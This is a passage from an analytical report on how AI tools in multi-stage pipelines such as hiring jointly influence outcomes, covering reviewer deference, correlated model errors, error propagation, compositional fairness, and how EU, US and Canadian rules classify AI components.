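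To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know how often staff override wrong advice and how often they override correct advice. The fault in Allegheny County made part of that comparison possible. An organisation could make the comparison itself by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations, then checking the decisions and the recommendations against later outcomes or an expert panel's judgment.

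Records of time spent and files opened are easier to collect, but they are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Nobody can read a medical file in an average of 1.2 seconds, but having the file open for ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone thought about it.

A change in decisions after reviewers start using a tool is just as ambiguous. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model for authorising care in 2021, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. An internal committee attributed the extra denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", according to minutes quoted by the Senate subcommittee. That may be right, but the same results could have occurred if reviewers had become quicker to agree with the model.

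Appeals provide some outside evidence, but only about people who appeal. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, because nobody re-examined the other 88%. If independent doctors read a few hundred of the unappealed files, chosen at random, the range would narrow considerably.

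## How influence and errors combine across stages

The combined influence of several tools can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate influences. Errors don't simply add up either, because a later step can correct an earlier error, pass it on or make it worse.

### A formula for joint influence

Let *S* be a set of components, which could be one tool, several tools or all of them. The influence of the set is the probability P, or share of cases, in which replacing its outputs makes a difference:

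*I*(*S*) = P(replacing all the outputs in *S* with reference outputs changes the outcome).

This is a tool's single-component influence when *S* contains only that tool, and the joint influence when *S* contains every AI tool in the pipeline.

As with a single tool, the result depends on the reference used for comparison. Comparing the tools with a recruiter shows whether they lead to different hires than people would have made, while comparing them with a random shortlist shows whether their outputs affect who is hired at all.

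When several tools are involved, it helps to treat the reference as a procedure rather than a fixed document. If a recruiter's ranking replaces the AI's, different people reach the next stage, so the reference summaries have to cover them instead of the original 50.

### Five tools that each change a few outcomes

Take 1,000 applicants who would all get an interview if experienced recruiters did every step. They go through five AI tools instead. Each tool independently rejects 10% of the applicants who reach it, and nobody reconsiders a rejection. The share who lose their interview is

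1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Testing the tools one at a time gives a lower figure. If a recruiter replaces one tool, an applicant benefits only if that tool would have rejected them and the other four would not. That is true of 6.6% of applicants (0.1 × 0.9⁴). The five results add up to only 33% because they leave out applicants whom two or more tools would have rejected.

The total changes if later tools can undo what earlier ones did. Say each tool passes on a yes or a no, and independently reverses the answer it receives in 10% of cases. Two reversals restore the original answer, so only an odd number of reversals changes the outcome. If *q*ₖ is the share of outcomes that differ after *k* tools, then

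*q*ₖ₊₁ = 0.9*q*ₖ + 0.1(1 − *q*ₖ).

Starting from zero, this gives *q*ₖ = (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, so after five tools the share is

(1 − 0.8⁵)/2 = 34%.

Here each tool has an influence of exactly 10%, and adding the five figures gives 50%, which is too high.

Hiring is usually closer to the first example, because later tools seldom receive applicants that an earlier one rejected. But real tools are unlikely to reject applicants independently of one another. If all five would reject the same 10% of applicants, such as those with career breaks, their joint influence is only 10%. Each tool's own influence is zero, because the other four would still reject the same people.

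### Three tools that agree

Overlap can hide much more than 10%. For example, suppose three ranking tools each name a best candidate and the manager hires whoever gets at least two votes. For one vacancy, all three tools name Ann, but a recruiter would have named Ben in each ranking.

Replacing one tool leaves Ann ahead by two votes to one, but replacing two or three gives Ben the job. If every vacancy works like this, each tool has an influence of 0% and the three together have 100%. Each vendor could then truthfully report that removing its product would not have changed any hire, even though the tools together decided every one.

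This can happen even if the manager doesn't count votes. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people gave up a correct income prediction about twice as often when three AIs agreed on a wrong one as when one of the three disagreed.

### Tools that can each veto an applicant

Testing tools separately can also overstate their combined influence. Suppose three tools check an applicant's licence, references and right to work, and the applicant goes forward only if all three approve. If the tools approve everyone and the reference output for each is a rejection, replacing any one tool's output changes every outcome, so each tool has an influence of 100%. The scores add up to 300%, although no set of tools can change more than 100% of outcomes.

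The same problem occurs with a milder reference. If stricter versions of the three tools would each have rejected the same 20 applicants out of 100, each tool's influence is 20%. These influences sum to 60%, but the joint influence is 20%.

How influential each tool appears also depends on the direction of the comparison. If all three tools reject an applicant and the reference approves them, replacing one tool doesn't change the outcome, because the other two vetoes remain. Each tool can therefore appear to control the outcome when all three approve an applicant, but to have no influence when all three reject one.

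### When separate tests give the wrong total

The table compares these arrangements. The last row adds a case where one tool handles warehouse jobs, another handles office jobs, and each changes the outcome for 10% of the employer's applicants.

| Arrangement | Each tool alone | Sum | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools making independent, final rejections | 6.6% | 33% | 41% |
| Five tools that can reverse a yes or no | 10% | 50% | 34% |
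| Three agreeing tools and a majority vote | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Three approving tools, each able to veto | 100% | 300% | 100% |
| Two tools handling different applicants | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Adding up the influence measured in separate tests of each tool understates their joint influence when removing one tool leaves another to produce the same result. The sum overstates joint influence when several tools could each change the same outcome alone, or when their changes cancel out. It is correct when each tool affects different cases and no outcome depends on a combination of tools.

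An employer can get a reliable upper limit by replacing the tools cumulatively. It replaces the first tool, then the first two together, and continues until it has replaced them all. Let *Y*₀ be the original outcome of a case and *Y*ₖ the outcome after *k* replacements. If the final outcome differs from the original, at least one step must have changed it, so

P(*Y*ₙ ≠ *Y*₀) ≤ P(*Y*₁ ≠ *Y*₀) + P(*Y*₂ ≠ *Y*₁) + … + P(*Y*ₙ ≠ *Y*ₙ₋₁).

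For the three agreeing tools, the steps change 0%, 100% and 0% of outcomes, which add up to the correct limit of 100%. For the five rejecting tools, they change 6.6%, 7.3%, 8.1%, 9% and 10%. These add up to exactly 41% because each replacement can only restore interviews.

Replacing one tool at a time, then restoring it, provides no such limit. The three agreeing tools' scores would add up to 0%, even though together the tools control every hire.

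However, the cumulative steps don't show which tool was responsible. When three tools agree, the second replacement always changes the outcome, whichever tool it is. The employer must also be able to replace all the tools in the same cases, which a vendor that supplies only one of them can't do.

### How many errors a reviewer lets through

Influence counts changed outcomes, whether they are better or worse. To count errors, let *e* be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after the review is

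*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 80% of its errors without introducing any new ones, 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If the reviewer defers to the tool and so corrects only 20% of its errors, 8% of the final decisions are wrong, four times as many, even though the tool is the same.

Reviewers can introduce enough new errors to cancel out the benefit of the ones they correct. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors but spoils 10% of its correct outputs raises the error rate to 11%.

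The formula also works for a series of tools, with each one correcting some of the errors it receives and adding others. After many stages, the error rate settles near

*f*/(*c* + *f*),

whatever it was at the start. If each stage corrects 20% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs, an initial error rate of 10% rises to about 18% after five stages and approaches 20%. If each stage corrects 80% instead, the rate falls to about 6%. In a long pipeline, the quality of the checking can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the first tool.

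This assumes that every stage receives enough information to reveal a mistake. A manager who reads only a summary can't correct its omissions, so *c* may be close to zero for the errors that an early tool is most likely to introduce.

### Reviewers who copy the same adviser

Adding more reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

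0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%.

If all three reviewers copy one AI adviser that is also right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time. If they each copy it half the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. Each reviewer is still 70% accurate in both cases, so testing them individually would not reveal the majority's loss of accuracy.

An AI adviser that is slightly more accurate than each reviewer can improve every reviewer's accuracy and still make the group less accurate. If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each reviewer's accuracy rises to 75%, but the majority's falls to 75%. Copying an AI that is right 90% of the time would improve both.

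*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) models a group vote in which each person forms a view, sees the AI's answer and copies it with a fixed probability before voting. In one example, 50 people choose among three options. On average, they are at least 30 percentage points more likely to pick the right option than either wrong one, but the AI is right only 20% of the time. If each person copies the AI 10% of the time, the model's lower bound on the group's chance of choosing correctly is 16%, compared with 79% if nobody copies it.

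That drop exaggerates the danger because the guarantee describes only the worst case. If about five of fifty people copied a bad adviser, the group would usually still outvote it. The formula penalizes copying so heavily that even an AI that is always right would lower the guarantee, to 68%. Karge and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the voting result they borrowed. Their model is therefore better for showing how copying removes independence than for measuring the harm.

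### Different language models, same mistakes

Buying tools from different vendors may not restore that independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different language models often make the same mistakes. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

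Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement arises simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the cause makes little difference to an applicant whom two tools misjudge in the same way.

The researchers also had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They used the scores to simulate employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none.

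Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and similar choices by employers also had some benefits. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model. Employers got the best hires by using the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection of models. The simulations concern separate employers, but if the ranking and scoring tools within one pipeline used similar models, their choices would overlap in the same way and weaken the pipeline's checks.

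Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

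*n*ₑ = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would be expected to be wrong 0.02% of the time. A manager who sees several tools agree could easily think their agreement is much stronger evidence than it is.

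Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. People share mistakes too, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were worth roughly four to six votes across three sets of questions.

Majority voting can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

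Checking the models in pairs can also lead to underestimating how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines how often all 67 models in a group fail on the same question, in which case no vote can select the right answer. On open-ended questions, estimates based on pairs of models understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed together, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task.

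### Errors that pass from one model to the next

In a pipeline, models also read each other's work. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such handover in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One language model drafted an answer, and a second gave the final answer using its own evidence, such as documents or a database description. They compared the second model's answers with and without the draft, for five receiving models on five sets of questions.

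The second model could answer 2,667 of the items correctly without the draft, but it got 297 of those (11%) wrong when it saw the draft. In the worst combination of model and questions, the share was 32%. The 11% includes items where the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the answers that became wrong and found that the second model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer in 77.

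Some of the obvious remedies failed. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" and telling the model to put its own evidence first both made no detectable difference. Letting the model answer before it saw the draft did not protect its correct answers either, although answering first is one of the better-supported remedies for people.

Withholding every draft would be a mistake, however, because accuracy fell by 21 to 25 percentage points when a correct draft was removed. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest removing only the drafts that are likely to be wrong, which requires identifying them reliably. On one set of questions, removing the drafts that a detector flagged would help only if at least 94% of them were wrong.

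Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through four stages. One model extracted figures from company accounts, another calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed it without seeing the accounts. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage and asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first model's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

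Much of the fall probably occurred because a wrong figure in a table is easier to check than a sentence about "cost headwinds" that relies on it. Some planted figures may also have disappeared from the text, leaving GPT-4o with nothing to flag. In another version of the pipeline, which had no checks, only 60.7% of the planted figures reached the final report.

Singh and Pawar then used a program to compare the models' figures with the correct ones. When the program ran only at the end, 58.4% of the planted errors survived, compared with 16.2% when it ran after each handover. The comparison favors the repeated checks because they passed corrections to the next model, whereas the final check could not correct anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a final reviewer with the source documents and the power to make changes would leave as many errors in place.

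The results show why catch rates are hard to combine. The three checks between stages missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but the actual rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to changes in how the models wrote the numbers, which made some errors harder to match. Multiplying the rates is accurate only if escaping one check does not affect the chance of escaping the next, but an error in an awkward format can escape several.

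### How much do errors grow?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents (language models that work through a task in steps and use tools) with teams of agents organised in several ways, across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and a program simply joined their outputs, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the work.

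Those numbers are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. They don't mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed at 53% of tasks, separate agents at 63% and coordinated teams at 54%. On average, then, separate agents failed about a fifth more often than single agents, and coordinated teams failed about as often as single agents.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. Compared with a single agent, coordinated teams did 81% better on financial analysis, which agents can divide into parts, and 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. After accounting for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the researchers found that their measure of error growth had no significant effect on performance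 by itself, but it was associated with worse performance on tasks that single agents already handled well.

Whether errors grow depends on the pipeline, and Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict this growth from a pipeline's individual models. They ran each question through a system of language models twice, once normally and once with a planted error. They measured how much each model's input and output changed between runs to estimate how strongly each model responds to an error. They then multiplied these estimates along each route through the system and added the products.

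The same method could apply to a mistake in AI-written hiring criteria, which can affect the five finalists through both the ranking tool and the scoring tool. Say the mistake shifts the ranking by 0.5 on some scale, and 0.4 of any shift in the ranking carries through to the final list. The scoring tool adds a further shift of 0.3. The total effect is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5.

Looking only at the ranking route would give 0.2.

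Across six system designs and three base models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the end result directly reached 0.47. An analyst who knows how the parts connect can therefore learn a good deal about the whole from separate measurements.

Yu and colleagues made those measurements by observing each model inside the working system, with the inputs it received from the others, so a vendor's ordinary product test would not supply them. They used factual questions and measured changes in the models' text, so the method may be less accurate at predicting who gets a job.

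### Fair components in an unfair pipeline

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) define a system as fair if it gives similar chances to people who are similar for the purpose of a task. They prove that combining systems that each meet this standard can produce a system that violates it.

One of their examples is online advertising, where an employer and a household-goods company compete to show an advertisement to two equally qualified people. Suppose the employer bids for each person 80% of the time. The household-goods company bids for one of them 50% of the time and for the other 10%, because their shopping habits differ, and it wins whenever it bids. The first person then sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and the second sees it 72% of the time, even though each company treated similar people alike for its own purposes.

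Dwork and Ilvento also consider tests that compare group averages. In their example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the people always pass and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If people need to pass only one of two such tests, 93.75% of group B succeed, compared with 87.5% of group A.

Hiring pipelines usually require applicants to pass every stage, which reverses the gap and can make it much larger. After five independent stages like this, 24% of group B (0.75⁵) would get through, compared with 52% of group A, even though every stage would pass a fairness test that compares the groups' average pass rates. The individual standard can fail too, because a person who always passes and one who passes 75% of the time differ by 25 percentage points after one stage and by 76 points after five.

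A tool that favours one group might offset a later tool that favours another, so a biased component does not prove that the pipeline is biased. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual components is not enough to show reliably whether a system is fair.

The order in which applicants are assessed can create unfairness even with a single fair assessor. If an employer considers applicants one by one and stops when the post is filled, people who hear about the job early, perhaps through friends at the company, have an advantage. Shuffling the full list before assessing anyone solves this. But Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method of selecting a fixed number of applicants can guarantee fairness if they arrive in the worst possible order and the employer doesn't know how many there will be.

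Testing the whole system helps only if the test compares the right groups. In another of their examples, a household-goods company bids heavily to advertise to new mothers, so fewer women see an employer's job advertisement. The employer then bids more for women in general and reaches equal numbers of men and women. But the extra advertisements go mostly to women without young children, because the household-goods company still outbids the employer for new mothers. A test that compared only men and women would miss this difference among women.

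## Rules that classify each AI component separately

A tool can influence anywhere from 0% to 100% of outcomes, but a legal duty either applies to the tool or doesn't. Legislators therefore need a threshold that a company can check before it sells or uses the tool. Some thresholds depend on the kind of task the tool performs, and others on how much weight its output carries. Almost all apply to one tool at a time.

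### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. They fall into eight areas, including employment, where the list covers AI intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the party that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. In the hiring example, the vendors are providers and the employer is the deployer.

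The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Article 6(3) of the act lets a provider exempt a listed system if the system has no *material influence*, meaning it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. The provider has to show that the system's intended task meets one of four conditions, but does not have to measure the system's influence. The European Commission interpreted these conditions in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026.

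The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for. The Commission excludes tools that make value judgements, such as labelling material "useful" or "less useful", or scoring or ranking it. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool for visa files can sort attachments into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it would lose the exemption if it hid documents or suggested next steps.

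A tool can also qualify by improving work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing a finished text or flagging contradictions in it, as long as it does not produce a materially different result. A tool that checks an official's decision and proposes another one does not qualify.

The third condition covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading first. The tool can then prompt a second look, but a person must properly review the case before changing the grade.

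The last condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment begins. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant law and guidance could qualify because that information is general, but a tool that evaluates a specific case or recommends an answer in it could not.

Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, and the Commission says there is no separate assessment of whether the system is risky. Yet it also tells providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of material influence. These instructions can conflict. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that checks lawyers' bar membership against an official register and answers "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Changing that answer could change the outcome for almost any applicant, since a firm can't employ an unlicensed lawyer as a lawyer. The exemption is still sensible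 because the answer is a fact that staff can easily check, so they can catch errors, and not because the tool has little influence.

The Commission also considers how close a preparatory task is to the final human decision. Closeness is a doubtful guide to influence, since hiring criteria come at the start of the process and affect every later step.

A provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to make the final decision. The Commission says that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and it treats human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk systems. So being formally advisory doesn't exempt any of the five hiring tools.

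### Profiling, self-assessment and registration

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement.

In two of its examples, the Commission classifies similar tools differently because only one profiles people. Both look for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. The first analyses anonymised records of past decisions and is exempt as a pattern detector. The second also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so it remains high-risk.

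Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt. Before selling a system they consider exempt, they must record its purpose, the exemption condition they rely on, and why it does no profiling. They must also register it in an EU database. Authorities can request this assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The 2026 regulation kept registration but removed two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The Commission encourages employers and other deployers to check the database before buying. An employer that does so will see which condition the vendor claims, but must ask the vendor for the reasons.

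### The five hiring tools under Article 6(3)

The next table applies the draft guidelines to the hiring example.

| Tool | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Depends on its input | Exempt if a person has already set the criteria, high-risk if the tool works them out |
| Organising tool | Exempt | Arranges the facts in CVs without judging them |
| Ranking tool | High-risk | Evaluates applicants and shapes the shortlist |
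| Summarising tool | Unclear | Selects facts about each applicant but may make no explicit assessment |
| Scoring tool | High-risk | Evaluates interview answers and recommends names |

The ranking and scoring tools are easy to classify as high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates", even though the recruiters can override it, and one that scores applicants' answers. Both tools also profile applicants by evaluating their suitability for a job.

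The drafting tool is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that takes tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already set and writes them up as a job description, but not one that generates the qualifications from a general description of the post. The manager's notes could count as either set qualifications or a general description. If the tool turns the manager's loose preference for five years' experience into a requirement, it has created a new criterion, but its vendor could still truthfully say that the tool is meant to write up the manager's own criteria.

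The organising tool closely matches one of the Commission's exempt examples, a system that arranges information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, so the final version may need a correction.) But if a recruiter searches the database for "five years' experience" and reads only the matches, the tool works as a hard filter. If it has misread a candidate's experience as shorter than that, the CV won't appear in the results and the recruiter won't know to look for it.

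The Commission's recruitment examples don't include a summarising tool. The Commission says that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk use altogether, but a summary alters the history by leaving parts of it out. A vendor could argue that the tool only presents facts and that the original file is still there. However, omitting the covering letter that explains a career gap is much like hiding a document, and the visa tool would lose its exemption if it did that. If the tool summarises each applicant against the selection criteria, it also comes close to assessing how well they fit the job.

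I expect many vendors to claim an exemption for summarising tools, at least until an authority or court rules on such a claim. Another part of the draft, on AI systems that work together, could remove some of these exemptions.

### Thresholds in the US and Canada

North American rules use many different thresholds. The table lists them roughly from the easiest to meet to the hardest.

| Rule | What brings a tool under it | Position in December 2026 |
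|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | It assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement | Applies to federal departments |
| California's civil rights rules on employment | It makes an employment decision or facilitates a person's decision | In effect since October 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Its output is a "substantial factor", meaning that it assists a decision and could alter the outcome | Repealed before it took effect |
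| Colorado's 2026 act | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| White House guidance for federal agencies | Its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Issued in April 2025 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Its output is the only criterion, outweighs every other one or overrules other conclusions | Enforced since July 2023 |
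| California's privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Duties for these tools start on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado has no broad AI rule in force. The 2024 act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start of the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

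Colorado's 2024 act applied if an output was capable of altering a decision. The new act applies only if the output affects the outcome, including by ranking, scoring or constraining (Mayer Brown, 2026). This is closer to the replacement test, since it requires asking what would have happened without the tool. The change could matter a lot, because an employer could argue that it would have rejected the same applicants anyway, and that would often be hard to disprove.

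The new act also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Three of the five hiring tools could fit that description. The vendor of the summarising tool, whose legal position in the EU is unclear, would have a much better argument for exclusion in Colorado.

When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the applicant gets a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days and the right to request human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) writes that the reviewer must have the authority to override the tool's output, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the output. A manager who reread only the AI summary presumably wouldn't meet that standard.

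New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion, a phrase the city's rules define by the three tests in the table. The weight test covers a tool whose output counts more than any other criterion. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to one AI score, 40% to another and 20% to an interview. Read literally, the test covers neither tool because the two scores tie, even though together they supply 80% of the weight. If the employer merged them into one score, the test would clearly apply.

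The test also relies on the employer's own account of how much weight it gives a score. The experiments on deference give little reason to trust a manager's estimate that a score counts for a third of the decision, even if the estimate is sincere.

California's civil rights rules cover even a tool that only facilitates a person's employment decision. Its privacy rules, however, don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The manager's choice among five finalists might well meet those conditions, but the rejection of the 950 applicants whom nobody looked at probably would not.

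Under California's privacy rules, a human reviewer can take a ranking tool out of the rules on automated decisions, whereas in the EU a reviewer has no effect on whether the tool is high-risk. California's approach gives employers an incentive to provide real review, which is useful if someone checks that the review happens, but otherwise it mainly rewards them for good paperwork.

Canada's low threshold works because a system's duties depend on its impact. Federal departments rate each system's impact from I to IV, based largely on how serious, lasting and reversible the decision's effects are. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A tool that assists with minor, reversible decisions is covered but must meet few requirements.

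### Scoring influence and consequences

Some schemes grade influence instead of setting a single cutoff. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging how far to trust computer models of medical devices. It bases a model's risk on *model influence* (the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence) and *decision consequence* (the harm a wrong decision could cause). The riskier the model, the more evidence its developers need that it works.

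In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the same approach in draft guidance on AI that companies use to support decisions about drugs. In one example, a drug can have a life-threatening side effect, and a model's output alone is used to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the model is high-risk. In another, AI checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could be serious, but staff also measure a sample of vials before releasing each batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium.

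The measured vials are independent evidence because the AI had no part in producing them. A hiring manager, by contrast, often sees the scoring tool's score alongside an AI summary of a file that the ranking tool selected. If an assessor counts the summary and the ranking as other evidence, each tool's influence looks smaller, even though AI produced almost everything the manager sees.

Suppose an employer rates influence and consequence from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, though V&V 40 and the FDA don't require multiplication. The three ranking tools that always agree each get a 1 for influence, because none can change the hire alone. If the employer rates the consequence of a bad hire as 3, each tool scores 1 × 3 = 3 out of a possible 9. Assessed together, the tools get a 3 for influence and score 3 × 3 = 9.

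Medical regulators use a similar grid for software, which the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published in 2014. Category IV is the highest risk.

| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it gives a doctor information or options that won't trigger an immediate action. It drives care if it guides what happens next, for example by sorting patients by urgency. If we applied this scale to hiring, the ranking tool would drive the decision and the summarising tool would only inform it. That seems right when the decision-maker can easily open the applicant's file. But if nobody opens it, the summary determines what the decision-maker can know about the applicant, so "inform" understates its influence.

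The rating can also determine how closely people supervise the tool. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes that people take an active part in decisions when the AI poses a medium or high risk, but only monitor it and step in when needed if the risk is low. This is a sensible use of people's time if the ratings are right. If a rating is too low, the tool gets too little supervision, and people may be less likely to notice the mistake.

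### When one score decides the tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the high-risk tier, whatever its average score, so that many small risks can't hide a serious one. Tier 3 agents need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, while Tier 1 agents need little more than documentation, logs and basic human supervision.

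The scheme's example of a decision-support agent scores 17 in total, or 17/12 = 1.42 on average, which is below the cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium risk. But the agent scores 3 for data sensitivity, because some tools of this kind handle regulated medical or financial data, so it goes into Tier 3.

The cut-off of 1.5 for the average score never changes an agent's tier in this scheme. A single 2 moves an agent to Tier 2, so any agent in Tier 1 must score 1 on every dimension and therefore average 1. The decision-support agent would be in Tier 2 even without its sensitive data, because it also scores 2 on three other dimensions.

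The scheme rates this advisory tool cautiously because of the data it handles, not because of its advice. The tool scores 1 for autonomy, since a person makes the decision, and 1 for "action authority", the lowest score, which covers tools that are "read-only or advisory". No dimension measures how often people follow its recommendations. If it worked with ordinary internal data, it would drop to Tier 2, even if its users accepted everything it recommended.

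Scores like these also leave a lot of room for judgement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric gives a 3 for action authority to an agent with full authority to carry out transactions. Yet their example of a transaction agent, a type they describe as making purchases and payments, scores 1 and is placed in Tier 2, below the agent that only gives advice. They describe the scores as illustrative, and some transaction agents may have limited authority, but a 1 seems too low for any agent that makes payments.

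The scheme assigns agents that work together the highest tier among them, so a high-risk agent cannot be classified lower by being grouped with harmless ones. The rule does not account for risk that comes from the combination, so five Tier 2 agents remain in Tier 2 however much influence they have together. Liu and colleagues plan to expand the framework for groups of agents.

### The case for classifying components

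Despite these gaps, classifying tools one at a time has advantages. A vendor knows its product's purpose before selling it, and an authority can check the vendor's claim against the product. Joint influence is much harder to use as a legal threshold, because two honest assessors could choose different reference outputs and get 20% and 60% for the same pipeline.

Component rules also fit how employers buy software, since they often use several vendors. The vendor of a CV organiser can't know which ranking tool a customer will add next year. If that vendor were legally responsible for the whole pipeline, the vendor might refuse to let customers combine its product with others, and large companies that sell every stage as a package would probably benefit.

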